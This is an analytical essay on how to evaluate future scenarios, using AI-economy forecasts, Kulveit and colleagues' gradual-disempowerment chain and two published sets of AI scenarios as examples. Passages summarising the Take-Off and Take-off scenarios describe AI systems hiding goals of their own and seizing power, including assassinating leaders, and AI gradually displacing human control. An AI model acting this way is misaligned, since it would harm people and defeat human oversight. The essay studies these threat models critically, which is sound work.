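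In Carson Group's *Will AI Lead to a Productivity Boom*, Sonu Varghese treats events that Citrini's scenario places at different times as if they happened together. Varghese says that strong GDP growth alongside a deflationary recession "doesn't compute", which would be right if both happened in the same quarter. Varghese then calculates that if national income grew by 8 percent and all the growth went to corporate profits, which make up less than a tenth of that income, profits would have to rise by more than 80 percent. That would make a collapse in share prices hard to explain, but Citrini's scenario has no such growth in the year of the collapse.

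Another of Varghese's questions, how the big technology companies can keep paying for data centres, is harder to answer. In the memo, they keep spending $150–200 billion a quarter. Several of them earn much of their money from advertising, and advertisers have little reason to pay if the people who see the adverts can't afford the products. The lenders who might cover the shortfall are in trouble too. Citrini's answer is that companies pay for AI out of the wages they save, but those savings can support growing AI budgets only as long as there are more wages to cut.

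Taken literally, "Ghost GDP" breaks the accounting identity. In Citrini's own example, the company pays $30 million less in wages, but all of that money still goes to somebody: $15 million goes to AI suppliers, and the rest either stays with the company as profit or reaches its customers as lower prices. The fault is easy to repair. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a paper that tests the idea formally, redefines Ghost GDP as the gap between the growth of output and the growth of labour income. If output grows by 3 percent and labour income falls by 2 percent, the gap is 5 percentage points, and the accounts still balance.

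The effect on GDP then depends on what the new recipients do with the money. Suppose GDP is $100, and workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar while owners spend 20 cents. If labour's share falls from 56 to 46 percent, $10 moves from workers to owners. Workers spend $9 less and owners spend $2 more, so consumption falls by $7. GDP falls too, unless investment, government spending or exports rise by $7 to make up the difference. The identity holds in both cases, so a critic can't use it to predict which one will happen.

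### The economists' replies to one another

The figures of 90 and 20 cents come from the economist Alex Imas's essay *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, published about a month before the memo. Imas imagines an island where 100 workers catch fish and harvest coconuts for 10 owners. Each owner wants 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and no more. Once machines do all the work, the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 items a day, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines stand idle.

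The essay expresses this as a formula in which output equals baseline spending (what people would buy whatever they earned) divided by one minus the fraction of each extra dollar that the economy as a whole spends. With labour's share at 60 percent, that fraction is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. If baseline spending is 38, output is 38 ÷ 0.38 = 100. Suppose labour's share then falls to 5 percent, and cheaper goods raise baseline spending only to 40 because people already have most of what they want. The fraction drops to 0.235 and output to about 52.

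Citrini's fall from 56 to 46 percent is much milder. In the same formula, it reduces output from 100 to about 85 if baseline spending doesn't change. Output stays at 100 if cheaper goods raise baseline spending by about 17 percent, and grows if they raise it by more. Flight says a lasting slump would require AI to take nearly every job, among other conditions, but this formula can produce a slump without that. However, this simple version assumes that nobody invests what the owners save. When Imas adds investment, the slump occurs only if interest rates can't fall far enough for companies to invest those savings. Imas thinks the conditions for a shrinking economy are probably too extreme to occur, partly because people keep finding new things to want and governments would step in.

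Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, reach a similar result in a formal model. Automation raises what the economy could produce, but it can also cause a slump because it lowers the share of income going to workers, who spend more of their income than others do. In the model, a central bank can turn the slump into a boom by loosening monetary policy, though not without difficulty. The model is a good answer to the objection that the basic story contradicts itself. It also counts against Citrini, which treats interest rate cuts as nearly useless because they don't make human work scarcer.

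Several critics argue that the memo leaves out price changes that would slow the decline it describes. Albrecht says that when AI makes services cheaper, people buy more of them or spend the savings elsewhere. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), asks where AI companies' revenue could come from if hardly anyone could afford the new output. These are objections about consistency under Kosow's definition, but the criterion is a theory about how quickly prices and spending adjust. Imas and the memo's critics can all accept the national accounts and still disagree about that theory. Settling the disagreement would require evidence about how people and companies behave, so it is a dispute about likelihood.

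The same is true of Krugman's objection. Krugman expects people who gain from AI to spend more as others spend less. The one exception would be if the losers were so deep in debt that they had to cut spending much more than the winners increased it, but Krugman sees no evidence for this. Citrini's scenario does include heavy debts for the losers, including their share of a $13 trillion mortgage market, so the two sides disagree about how fragile those borrowers are.

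Flight's remaining objections mostly concern speed. New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as the easy uses run out. In early 2026, job postings for software engineers were 11 percent higher than a year before, and a survey showed no surge in the number of people using AI at work every day. If the spiral took fifteen years instead of two, the memo would have the wrong dates but might keep the same mechanism. (Workers and governments would have more time to respond, so the ending might change too.)

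Flight also argues that replacing office workers would take far more computing power than they use now. As demand rose, computing would become more expensive, and companies would stop replacing workers once the machines cost more than the workers. In April, Flight (2026) argued in *The Economics of Intelligence* that the computing needed rises with the square of a task's complexity. This could become an objection to the memo's consistency if someone worked out how much computing the memo requires at each date and showed that nobody could build it in time. In the memo, the median American uses 400,000 tokens a day by March 2027 (tokens are the fragments of text that language models process), ten times as many as at the end of 2026. A critic could start by comparing that rise with the number of chips that manufacturers can deliver in three months. However, total use need not have risen tenfold,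 because part of the rise in the median might come from AI spreading beyond its heaviest users.

Historical precedent also helps in judging how likely a scenario is. Varghese finds it extremely unlikely that companies would keep all the gains from higher productivity, and says it has never happened. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports a reply based on the "Engels' pause", a period in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries when British output per head grew while wages stagnated. This example makes the falling labour share in Citrini's scenario easier to believe, but not the slump, because output kept growing during the pause.

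### How much a consistent scenario proves

Citrini's memo passes the consistency test, then, as long as Ghost GDP isn't read literally, and so does a scenario that predicts the opposite. *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE BOOM* (Bloch, 2026) copied the memo's format, including the date of June 30, 2028, but opened with unemployment at 3.1 percent where the memo had 10.2 percent. Bloch called the pessimistic case "internally consistent" and attacked its assumptions instead, saying that people had made them about new technology for two centuries and had always been wrong. Unemployment can't be at both levels on the same date, so at least one of the scenarios is false, but the consistency test can't show which.

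The small matrix gives the same result on a larger scale. The checks removed 21 of the 81 combinations, with no need to wait until 2050. At most one of the other 60 can describe the country in that year, and some may be futures that nobody has thought of writing down. Kosow cites a study by Schweizer and Kriegler, who used cross-impact analysis to re-examine the storylines behind a well-known set of climate emissions scenarios. They found that the published storylines varied widely in internal consistency, and that several fully consistent ones were missing from the set.

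Choosing between two consistent scenarios means comparing the assumptions that make them differ. This is difficult with Citrini's memo because, as Smith complains in Noahpinion, the memo has no explicit model, so readers have to guess why the economy crashes.

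## Can a reader see why each step follows?

A reader puzzled by the crash in Citrini's memo might want a record of how the firm put the story together, or a clearer account of why each event leads to the next. The record would improve the memo's traceability, which is the degree to which an outsider can follow how writers got from their assumptions to their scenario. The clearer account would improve its causal transparency, which means that the scenario gives each step's cause, the actors who carry it out and the conditions under which it would fail.

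Kosow treats traceability as a substitute for having helped build the scenario. The people who built it know what they guessed and where they disagreed, but everyone else needs an honest account. That account should explain which future developments the group considered, how it thought they affect one another, why it combined them as it did, and why it published these scenarios rather than a larger or smaller set.

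Kosow's 32 interviews about the German and Lima projects covered people who had built the scenarios and people who had not. Both groups could easily see which developments the teams had considered. Outsiders, and insiders who didn't know the method, found it much harder to see how one development was supposed to affect another. Experts using the method must write down a justification for every influence they rate, but this reasoning, which a critic needs most, was no longer visible after the teams turned the ratings into stories and tables. Two projects are a small sample, so other projects may differ.

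### Arrows without causes

A complete record can still leave the causes vague. If the planners in Leeds filmed their workshop and published the film, an outsider could trace the arrow from "population growth" to "rationing" back to a sticky note and still not know how one leads to the other. Perhaps more people use more water, or perhaps the company spends its repair budget on connecting new houses. Conversely, a lone author may explain every cause clearly but keep no notes on where the ideas came from.

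Poorly defined causal arrows seem to be common in scenario work. Cairns and Wright (2018) write in *Advanced Methods in Scenario Development* that their own workshop method leaves "cause" undefined in practice, so participants often draw arrows of influence in a simplistic way. *Scenario planning with a sociological eye* (MacKay and Stoyanova, 2017) lists ten steps of the usual Intuitive Logics procedure. Groups map influences in the third step and test the finished stories for coherence, plausibility and surprise in the eighth. None of the ten steps involves asking under what conditions an arrow would fail.

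*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a path from lost jobs to unaffordable necessities. That step follows only if nobody else provides an income to the people who lose their jobs. The condition is easy to miss because the link looks obvious, but a reader can find it by asking when the step would fail. Much of what the study proposes for managing this risk addresses that condition, by making sure that people's needs are met.

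Derbyshire and Wright (2017), in *Augmenting the Intuitive Logics scenario planning method*, blame the problem on a narrow idea of causation. They argue that planners look mostly for what Aristotle called efficient causes, which are earlier events that bring about later ones, and should also look for his other three kinds. A material cause is what a thing is made of or, more broadly, the conditions that let it change state, as cold lets water turn to ice. Formal causes are structures, such as laws and plans, that help or hinder action. Final causes are the motives of people with the power to act.

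In Leeds, the efficient cause of water rationing might be a dry summer, but a planner who stops there has explained only the weather. The material cause might be iron mains so old that many of them burst in the same winter. The formal cause might be a rule that lets the company raise its bills only every five years, and the final cause might be the directors' preference for paying dividends over repairing the mains. Each answer gives a critic something else to check. The answers also show how one cause can block another, since a dry summer would not lead to rationing if the directors had repaired the mains. The categories overlap, because whoever wrote the five-year rule also had a motive, but a planner can use the questions without worrying about the labels.

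MacKay and Stoyanova put most weight on actors and the structures around them, and think Shell's planners succeeded in the 1970s partly because they understood both. Shell's older forecasting system had missed several signs of trouble in the oil market. Arab countries resented Western support for Israel, Libya wanted a larger share of the revenue, and Saudi Arabia already earned more from oil than it could use at home. A producer that can't use more money has a reason to leave oil in the ground, and a chart of past production would not show that reason. In January 1973, Shell's scenarios included one in which the oil price rose fivefold. MacKay and Stoyanova acknowledge one sceptic's suggestion that Shell simply had a talented team that happened to be right.

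### States that live on AI revenue

Kulveit and colleagues compress a long argument into the claim that states living on AI profits have little reason to represent their citizens. Their main historical parallel is the rentier state, political scientists' term for a state that relies more on outside income, such as oil revenue, than on taxing its own people. The full argument has about six steps, spread over several chapters of the paper.

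| Link | Who acts, and why | Historical parallel | What pushes back | What finding would break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI does much of the paid work | Firms, to cut costs and keep up with rivals | Earlier automation, which points the other way | New jobs; laws that require human oversight | Wages keep their share of national income even where AI can do most tasks |
| 2. State revenue shifts from wages to AI profits | Finance ministries, to replace lost income tax | Rentier states | Companies lobby or move their profits abroad | Governments replace most of the lost money with other taxes on households |
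| 3. The budget depends less on citizens, and citizens depend more on the state | Governments, to support people without wages | States that built schools because they needed skilled workers (the same link in reverse) | Wide ownership of shares in AI companies | Most households without wages live on dividends |
| 4. Politicians give less weight to what citizens want | Politicians in office, because concessions now gain them less | Rentier states | Elections | Democracies that came to live on oil money stayed as responsive as before |
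| 5. Protest and disobedience lose their force | Governments, because machines don't refuse orders and rival states are automating too | None | Parliaments and officers who insist on human control | Mass protest keeps working against the most automated police forces |
| 6. Governments withdraw rights or let them become a formality | Governments, because it now costs them little | No close one | Courts; pressure from abroad | Governments that could safely withdraw rights leave them in place |

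The links, the motives and the rentier parallel come from Kulveit and colleagues. A critic has to supply some of the opposing forces and all of the findings in the last column. Jedlička's complaint that opposing forces are missing is a good reason to give them their own column.

History is evidence against the first link, since American workers have received around 60 percent of GDP for over a century, through several waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues cite this figure but reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, which left people free to move to harder ones, while AI may be able to do the harder ones too. So the link depends on a claim about what AI can do, and a critic should test that claim instead of relying on the history of automation. They also expect laws that require human oversight to work only temporarily. The more such a law costs companies, the more they gain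 by avoiding it, and a country that enforces it may fall behind one that doesn't.

Separating the second link from the third shows that a force that opposes the chain at one link can strengthen it at the next, which is easy to miss in the one-sentence version. For example, Kulveit and colleagues propose a progressive tax on AI revenue as one remedy, with some of the money going to people. But that tax is also how the state comes to depend on AI profits. They warn that using the state to repair the economy makes people more dependent on the state, which then has economic leverage over them.

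The fourth link needs the most explanation, because "the state" has no motives of its own. A finance minister may stop caring how much citizens earn, but a member of parliament still needs their votes, whether wage taxes or AI profits pay for the hospitals. The link holds only if the change in revenue changes politicians' own motives. In the rentier account, this can happen in two ways. People who pay no tax take less interest in politics, and a government with money to hand out can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. The loss of interest could happen in any democracy, but buying the army matters most in countries where the army decides who governs.

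Bradfield, Derbyshire and Wright (2016), in *The critical role of history in scenario thinking*, want planners to make more use of history because it helps them to think about causes. That works only if planners ask what the past case shows. Most of the Gulf monarchies had no elected government to lose when the oil money arrived, so they show at most that such money can delay representation, whereas the AI chain requires established democracies to lose it. Norway was a democracy with a working tax system when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Venezuela fits the chain better because it lived largely on oil and its democracy broke down, but that took about four decades, and oil may not have been the reason. Two countries are too few to settle the question. Comparing many countries before and after they began to receive such income would test the fourth link properly, without waiting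 for AI.

Unlike an oil field, a company that profits from AI may be able to move abroad, and this could also change the scenario's ending. A government that depends on a few such companies might have to please them as it once had to please taxpayers. Citizens would then lose influence to the companies rather than to the state.

The historical parallel ends at the fifth link because an oil-funded ruler still needs soldiers, who can refuse to fire. So history can help readers judge the first four links but is of little use for the last two.

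### Why a detailed story feels likelier than it is

Every cell of the table adds detail to the story, which makes readers more prone to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a combination of claims more probable than one of them alone. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, participants read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student deeply concerned about social justice. About 85 percent judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller.

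Some researchers doubt that this is a real error. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* points out that participants lack a lot of information about Linda that the experimenters might have. Participants may also take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who isn't a feminist" when it appears next to "bank teller and feminist". However, *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, a study of how people judge probabilities, notes that the effect has appeared in many populations and kinds of task.

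The language explanation works poorly for the experiment closest to scenario planning, because no participant saw both versions. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked some of the participants, most of them professional analysts, for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others for the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The typical estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and more than three times as high, 0.47 percent, for the suspension with an invasion.

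Much of a scenario's persuasiveness seems to come from the causal link between its parts. Of 115 students, 58 percent thought a man in a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack, which is impossible because the second group includes the first. When Tversky and Kahneman made the person over 55 a different man, so that his age could no longer explain the heart attack, the share making this error fell to 29 percent.

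Causal transparency asks writers to explain why each step follows, but an explanation can make a scenario more convincing without making it more probable. Many readers would doubt the bare claim that "governments will stop listening to citizens." They would find it more convincing with a finance minister, a shrinking wage bill and a comparison to oil states, though these details make it no more probable. Vague writing doesn't solve this problem, because it gives critics nothing specific to challenge.

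It helps to rate the parts of a scenario before the whole. In another version of the heart attack problem, 65 percent of students made the error when they estimated percentages directly, but only 31 percent did when they first estimated how many of the men were over 55. *Burdensome Details*, an essay on the fallacy, similarly recommends taking each detail of a story about the future separately and asking how anyone knows it. If a futurist describes an arms race in nanotechnology that begins when China refuses to honour a treaty, the reader should ask why it has to be China.

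Suppose a reader judges the six links separately and gives each an 80 percent chance, as in the ten-link story about Leeds. The chance of the whole chain is then 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent, so the reader should consider it unlikely even though each link is likely.

The result is very sensitive to the estimates. The chain's probability is 0.12 if each link is given 70 percent, and 0.53 if each is given 90 percent. Few people could say with confidence whether the fourth link deserves 70 or 90 percent, so 0.26 is much more useful as a warning about long chains than as an estimate.

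### What the multiplication leaves out

A commenter on *Burdensome Details* replies that people who write detailed futures usually mean that something like this will happen, and include the details to make an abstract point clear. For instance, Kulveit and colleagues describe at least two other ways governments could stop answering to citizens. AI systems might shape what voters believe, so that elections no longer reflect the voters' own wishes. Or officials might leave so much drafting and administration to AI that neither citizens nor politicians could follow what the government was doing.

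If three independent routes each have a 0.26 chance of succeeding, the chance that all three fail is 0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74, or about 0.40, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.60. These routes are not independent, though, since all three begin with AI replacing people. If they share a first link with a chance of 0.8 and are independent after that, the combined chance falls to about 0.56. Sharing more links would lower it further. So anyone who defends a scenario by saying that many routes lead to it should show where those routes separate.

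Correlation between the links of a single chain has the opposite effect. The 80 percent figures were supposed to be conditional on the earlier links, but people easily forget this and judge each link by itself. Suppose AI is equally likely to be a very good substitute for people, which would give every link a 95 percent chance, or a mediocre one, which would give every link 65 percent. Each link still has an 80 percent chance on average, but the chance of the whole chain is half of 0.95⁶ plus half of 0.65⁶, which is about 0.41, rather than 0.8⁶, which is about 0.26. The chance is higher because the first few links holding would be evidence that AI is a very good substitute, which would make the later links more likely.

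Splitting can also make an argument look weaker than it is. A critic might divide the fourth link into four smaller ones: politicians notice that revenue no longer depends on voters' wages, they change their priorities, their parties go along with it, and voters fail to punish them. If the critic gives each of these 80 percent as well, the fourth link drops from 0.8 to 0.41 without any new evidence about politicians. Splitting all six links this way produces 24 steps and a total probability of less than half a percent. Each of the four smaller steps would need about 95 percent to keep the original 0.8, but people who call a step "likely" rarely raise the figure when the step gets smaller.

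Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who use scenarios to judge probabilities tend to favour an outcome reached by a series of likely steps over an equally probable one that could come about in many unlikely ways. A vivid account of the revenue chain may therefore lead readers to overestimate the probability of that chain and underestimate the other routes to the same outcome.

### How much detail is enough

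A simple way to test a detail is to change it and see whether anything else in the story has to change. If India rather than China refuses to honour the nanotechnology treaty, the arms race can probably go ahead as before, so naming China just makes the story more vivid. If the state in the revenue chain replaces its lost wage taxes with other taxes on households, the main reason for the later steps is gone. The story therefore needs to specify where the revenue comes from, and a critic can challenge that claim.

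The same idea shows when to stop splitting links. A link deserves its own line if it has its own actor or if a finding could disprove it without disproving its neighbours. The second and third links of the revenue chain pass, because a state could get its revenue from AI profits while its citizens lived on dividends. A separate step in which politicians "notice" where the money comes from probably fails, since it is hard to imagine a finding that would disprove it but not the rest of the fourth link.

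Scenario writers often add details such as the date of a riot, the name of a minister or a line from a future newspaper. These details can help readers imagine an unfamiliar world, and they are not dishonest. But they make the story more convincing without making it easier to refute, so a reader who wants to judge the argument should first remove them and see how convincing the rest is.

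## How can one tell whether a set of scenarios leaves something out?

Removing a scenario's vivid details and testing the links that remain doesn't reveal which futures were left out. That requires checking coverage, which is how much of the range of relevant possibilities a set of scenarios represents. Coverage applies only to the set as a whole. The scenario in which Leeds runs out of water is no worse for leaving out the chemical spill, but if no scenario in the set includes one, the set has a gap.

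Gaps are harder to find than contradictions because the critic has to notice what is missing. Planners therefore look for them indirectly, by checking how much the scenarios differ from one another or whether every state of every factor appears in at least one scenario.

### How far apart are the scenarios?

To measure how much scenarios differ, a planner has to describe them all by the same factors, as in the consistency matrix. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) makes this easy because it scores five scenarios from 1 to 5 on six factors. The table gives the scores on four of them. High security means AI systems behave as intended and do little damage. High displacement means they mostly replace workers instead of helping them.

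| Scenario | What happens by 2030 | Capability | Security | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress slows and AI disrupts less than expected | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Progress slows, but cheap open models spread and so does misuse | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | AI can do most remote work, but people stay involved and new jobs appear | 3 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
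| Transformation Economy | AI can do most remote work and replaces many office workers | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at nearly everything and hides goals of its own | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The simplest way to measure the distance between two scenarios is to add up the gaps between their scores. Slow Burn and Take-Off differ by 4 on capability, 3 on security, 4 on displacement and 2 on cooperation, so they are 13 apart. If a minister has time to read only three scenarios and wants the three that differ most on these four factors, the best choice is Slow Burn, Augmented Growth and Take-Off. The three distances between them add up to 6 + 13 + 13 = 32. Replacing Slow Burn with Open Frontier lowers the total to 30.

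A fifth factor from the same report is distribution, which is high when many companies and countries have access to the best AI. The five scenarios, in the order of the table, score 3, 5, 3, 1 and 2 on it. Below, the number before each arrow is the distance on four factors, and the number after it is the distance on all five.

| | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
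|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 5 → 7 | 6 → 6 | 7 → 9 | 13 → 14 |
| Open Frontier | | 9 → 11 | 6 → 10 | 8 → 11 |
| Augmented Growth | | | 7 → 9 | 13 → 14 |
| Transformation Economy | | | | 6 → 7 |

Open Frontier, Augmented Growth and Take-Off now add up to 36, and the earlier choice adds up to 34. So the minister should read Open Frontier instead of Slow Burn, even though neither scenario has changed.

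Adding the report's sixth factor, adoption, puts Slow Burn back ahead, 40 to 38. Without displacement, the scores would tie at 32. In its earlier set, the office counted displacement as part of adoption. It separated the two after comments from peer reviewers.

The choice of scenarios also depends on the selection rule. A planner who wants to avoid near-duplicates might choose the three scenarios whose closest pair is furthest apart. On the original four factors, that rule already favours Open Frontier over Slow Burn, because Slow Burn is only 6 away from Augmented Growth.

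A planner can easily try several rules, but the dependence on factors is a deeper problem because the calculation counts only differences that somebody thought to score. If two scenarios had the same scores on all six factors, the distance between them would be zero, even if people ran the country in one and AI systems ran it in the other.

### Making sure that every state appears

Choosing scenarios by distance can also leave out possibilities that are on the list. Slow Burn, Augmented Growth and Take-Off, the three chosen when distance is measured on six factors, score 3, 3 and 2 on distribution. A minister who read only those three would miss both the world in which two companies dominate AI and the one in which open models nearly match closed ones.

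*Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning* (Seeve and Vilkkumaa, 2022) offers a solution to this problem. The method starts from a consistency matrix, with ratings from −3 to 3, and averages the ratings within each combination of states. A computer keeps the most consistent combinations, perhaps 1,000 or 10,000, and looks for the smallest group that includes every state found among them. If several groups are equally small, it picks the one whose least consistent combination has the highest average rating.

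A factor with four states needs at least four scenarios, since each scenario can contain only one of them. In a simplified example about a Finnish electricity company, four combinations cover all ten states of three factors, and each has a consistency of 2.33. Another group of four has a higher average, 2.42, but the method rejects it because two of its combinations score only 2.

Seeve and Vilkkumaa also map the combinations, using a distance that gives extra weight to rare states. The squared distance between two combinations is the sum of 1/p over the states that only one of them has, divided by the number of factors. Here p is the share of all the kept combinations that have the state. If two combinations of four factors differ on only one factor, and each of the two differing states appears in half of the kept combinations, the squared distance is (2 + 2)/4 = 1. If one of those states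 instead appears in only a tenth, it is (2 + 10)/4 = 3. Unusual combinations therefore tend to lie far from the others on the map, which helps a planner look for gaps.

In 2017, consultants used the approach to help Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization prepare scenarios for 2030. Ten factors with four states each gave about a million combinations, and the computer kept 10,000. Four scenarios could have covered all forty states. But the client wanted five, and wanted some of them to include states that the most consistent combinations might lack, so the team chose them by hand with the help of the map. The case is better evidence for the map than for the automatic choice. (The map is also rough, since its two dimensions captured only about 31 percent of the variation.)

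The team drew its ten factors from existing reports and 20 expert interviews, keeping those it judged most important and most uncertain. If it dropped an important factor at that stage, the scenarios would still leave it out even if they covered all forty states.

*Quality Key Figures for Developing Future Scenarios* (Graessler and Oezcan, 2024) proposes a much vaguer measure, a figure for "heterogeneity" meant to ensure enough "differentiability" between scenarios. It gives no formula, so two teams could rate the same set differently. The figure also counts variety in the intended readers, so a team might raise its rating by describing one future to three audiences. Eight managing directors in a German engineering group tried this figure along with two others and said that the figures made strategic decisions easier to follow and defend, but they might have said the same about a set with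 a large gap in it.

In scenario discovery, analysts run a computer model many times and look for a simple range of inputs that produces the outcomes they care about. Kwakkel's *A generalized many-objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* defines coverage as the share of all the runs of interest that fall within that range. Density is the share of the runs within the range that are of interest. Both measures are exact, but a cause that the modellers left out can't lower either of them.

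### Finding what nobody listed

Most remedies involve asking more people, or different ones. Davies (2020), in *Evaluating the future*, starts from the idea of Ross Ashby, an early theorist of control systems, that a model needs enough possible states to mirror the part of the world its users want to influence. Many planning groups pick two drivers of change and write one story for each corner of a two-by-two grid. Davies thinks four futures is a poor selection when events are so hard to predict. But scenarios chosen mainly for contrast can become exaggerated and oversimplified.

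Davies runs online exercises in which participants extend one another's stories, so that a single opening branches into many futures. In some exercises, participants then sort the finished stories into two piles and explain the difference. After an exercise about the coronavirus pandemic, one difference they identified was between stories with "liberals as bogeymen" and stories with "liberals as saints". A planning team probably wouldn't have listed that factor at the start. Sorting seems the most direct way to find unlisted factors, although Davies had used it only a few times, and it can't reveal how the stories people wrote differ from the ones they didn't. Davies suggests having outside observers look for missing storylines, actors and events, but reports no results from doing so.

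There is little evidence that more varied authorship makes a set of scenarios more complete. Davies sees no grounds for assuming that stories written by many people are generally more probable or more desirable than others, but this leaves open whether they cover more. In *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, Persson, Amann and colleagues tested a workshop that used generative AI to let people take a larger part in writing scenarios about recycling in Borås, Sweden. However, more authors may not add more factors, especially if they all get help from the same language model.

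More than 70 experts contributed to the original scenarios in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, but displacement became a separate factor only in the update. The office also commissioned research on what the public thought of the original five scenarios, but asking people to comment on finished scenarios is different from asking them to propose another.

Outside review sometimes changes a set of scenarios, as the peer reviewers' comments on displacement did, but such cases don't show how many gaps the reviewers missed. A better test would be to give the same brief to a uniform group and a mixed one, then count the factors that only one group named. An easier check is to compare two existing sets on the same subject.

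### Does slow loss of human influence get its own path?

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that advises policymakers, published *The future of AI*, which is a good set to compare with the UK one. It has five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms race and Take-off), each with two endings. To build them, the team started with 25 parameters and kept nine, each with a yes or no answer, such as whether AI can greatly speed up AI research. The team then filtered and grouped the resulting 512 (2⁹) combinations.

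All nine parameters fit under the UK factors of capability, distribution, security and cooperation. None matches adoption or displacement. The centre considered the spread of AI and job losses but dropped both as "downstream", meaning they mostly follow from other parameters. This is a sensible way to avoid counting the same thing twice, but it makes it easy to miss gradual disempowerment, a thesis about what happens as downstream effects accumulate. None of the centre's parameters measures how much influence people have.

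The centre deliberately left out futures in which powerful open models are available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It didn't consider such futures unlikely, but thought misuse mattered more for policy. Excluding this pair of answers removes 128 of the 512 combinations. Because the centre explains the decision, a reader who disagrees can put those futures back.

Slow loss of human influence appears in the stories mainly as part of Take-off. By 2030, AI systems run whole organisations, and human leaders merely approve their recommendations. In the ending "The cognitive revolution", personalised entertainment distracts people from politics, and many partly withdraw from civic life. AI systems still consult people but no longer act only in their interest. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues describe, but it follows a sudden surge in AI's abilities, which their thesis doesn't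 require, and it ends with humanity pausing to choose its own future. In the other ending, AI systems with hidden goals take over suddenly, having dozens of leaders assassinated within a day. The thesis doesn't require a sudden takeover either.

Other scenarios contain traces of what is missing. In Arms race, commanders approve simulations instead of planning operations. In Big AI, a handful of companies become strong enough to defy governments, so influence passes to their owners and executives. The most interesting trace is in "Licensed utopia", the happier ending of Diplomacy, where governments tax AI companies at 25 percent and begin large-scale redistribution as unemployment rises. These steps resemble the second and third links of the revenue chain, in which states start to rely on AI profits and citizens start to depend on the state. The story presents them as part of a successful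 adjustment and doesn't address whether governments would keep listening to those citizens.

The set therefore has no ending in which AI improves slowly and people still lose their influence. Nine of the ten endings stop between 2028 and 2032, which may be too soon for a slow process to finish. This could justify the omission, but the tenth ending continues to 2196, so the authors were willing to look further ahead when a story needed it. They also asked 20 outside experts about gaps, among other things, and responded to feedback by adding a less violent ending to Arms race. They acknowledge that some perspectives may still be underrepresented.

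The UK set comes closer. In Transformation Economy, AI systems generally behave as intended, but people overrule them less and less and gradually lose influence over decisions. In its outlook to 2040, the Government Office for Science expects people to become increasingly disempowered even if the systems remain secure. Here too, the loss of influence is part of a story about something else, in this case the economy. The minister who asked for the three most different scenarios would not read about it, because Transformation Economy is not among those three whether the calculation uses four, five or six factors.

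## Must a good scenario change minds or decisions?

Suppose the minister reads Transformation Economy after all. Its story of people gradually losing influence could change how the minister thinks governments work, or which AI policy the minister prefers, or neither. Some standards judge scenarios by such effects. *The Scenario Culture* (2019), a guide to scenario analysis in climate, energy and law, lists "relevant" and "challenging" among the conditions for a good scenario. In *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019) want a planning method to challenge participants' current thinking without threatening them, and to end in a list of actions with deadlines and people responsible for each.

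A scenario can change what people believe without changing what they decide, or the reverse. A planner in Leeds may learn from a scenario why the water mains keep bursting and still vote for the same budget. Another may vote for a new budget after reading a frightening story that taught them nothing about the mains.

### How to measure a changed mind

A mental model is the set of assumptions about how the world works that a person reasons from. Many of these assumptions are unstated. A director of the water company may never have said that it will rain as much in the next thirty years as in the last thirty, but every plan the director approves depends on it. Researchers can't observe a mental model, so they ask questions whose answers should depend on it. Before the exercise, they might ask participants whether the company should build a new reservoir and how sure they are. They ask the same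 questions afterwards and compare the answers.

People also change their answers for other reasons. Someone may tick "somewhat certain" on Monday and "highly certain" on Thursday after talking to a colleague, or may give the answer they guess the organisers want. A control group, which answers both times but skips the exercise, shows how much change would have happened anyway. If researchers assign people to the groups at random, the groups should start out roughly alike.

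Few studies of scenario planning meet that standard. In *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention*, Balarezo and Nielsen (2017) reviewed 137 articles and judged the evidence for the effects of scenario planning insufficient. They also thought the evidence potentially unreliable, because much of it comes from practitioners describing their own projects.

### What the experiments found

In one of the better-designed studies, *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) randomly assigned 252 graduate management students to a full scenario exercise, part of one, or a control group. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, people may prefer a plan that "saves 90 percent of the city's water" to one that "loses 10 percent". This is a mistake whatever the future brings, so researchers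 can count reducing it as an improvement without waiting for outcomes.

Meissner and Wulf also found that scenario planning improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. That result is weaker because the students reported the quality of their own decisions, as Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) note in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*.

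Phadnis and colleagues studied experienced people facing real decisions. They ran workshops at three American transport agencies for experts who included owners of freight firms, company executives and government planners. In the first two workshops, each expert began by filling in a questionnaire about whether the agency should make each of about fifteen investments, such as highways and rail lines, and how sure they were. The experts then read one scenario about the next thirty years, watched a video about it, discussed it in a group and used poker chips to vote on which investments would be useful in it. They filled in the questionnaire again after this, and a third time after hearing from the groups that had worked on other scenarios.

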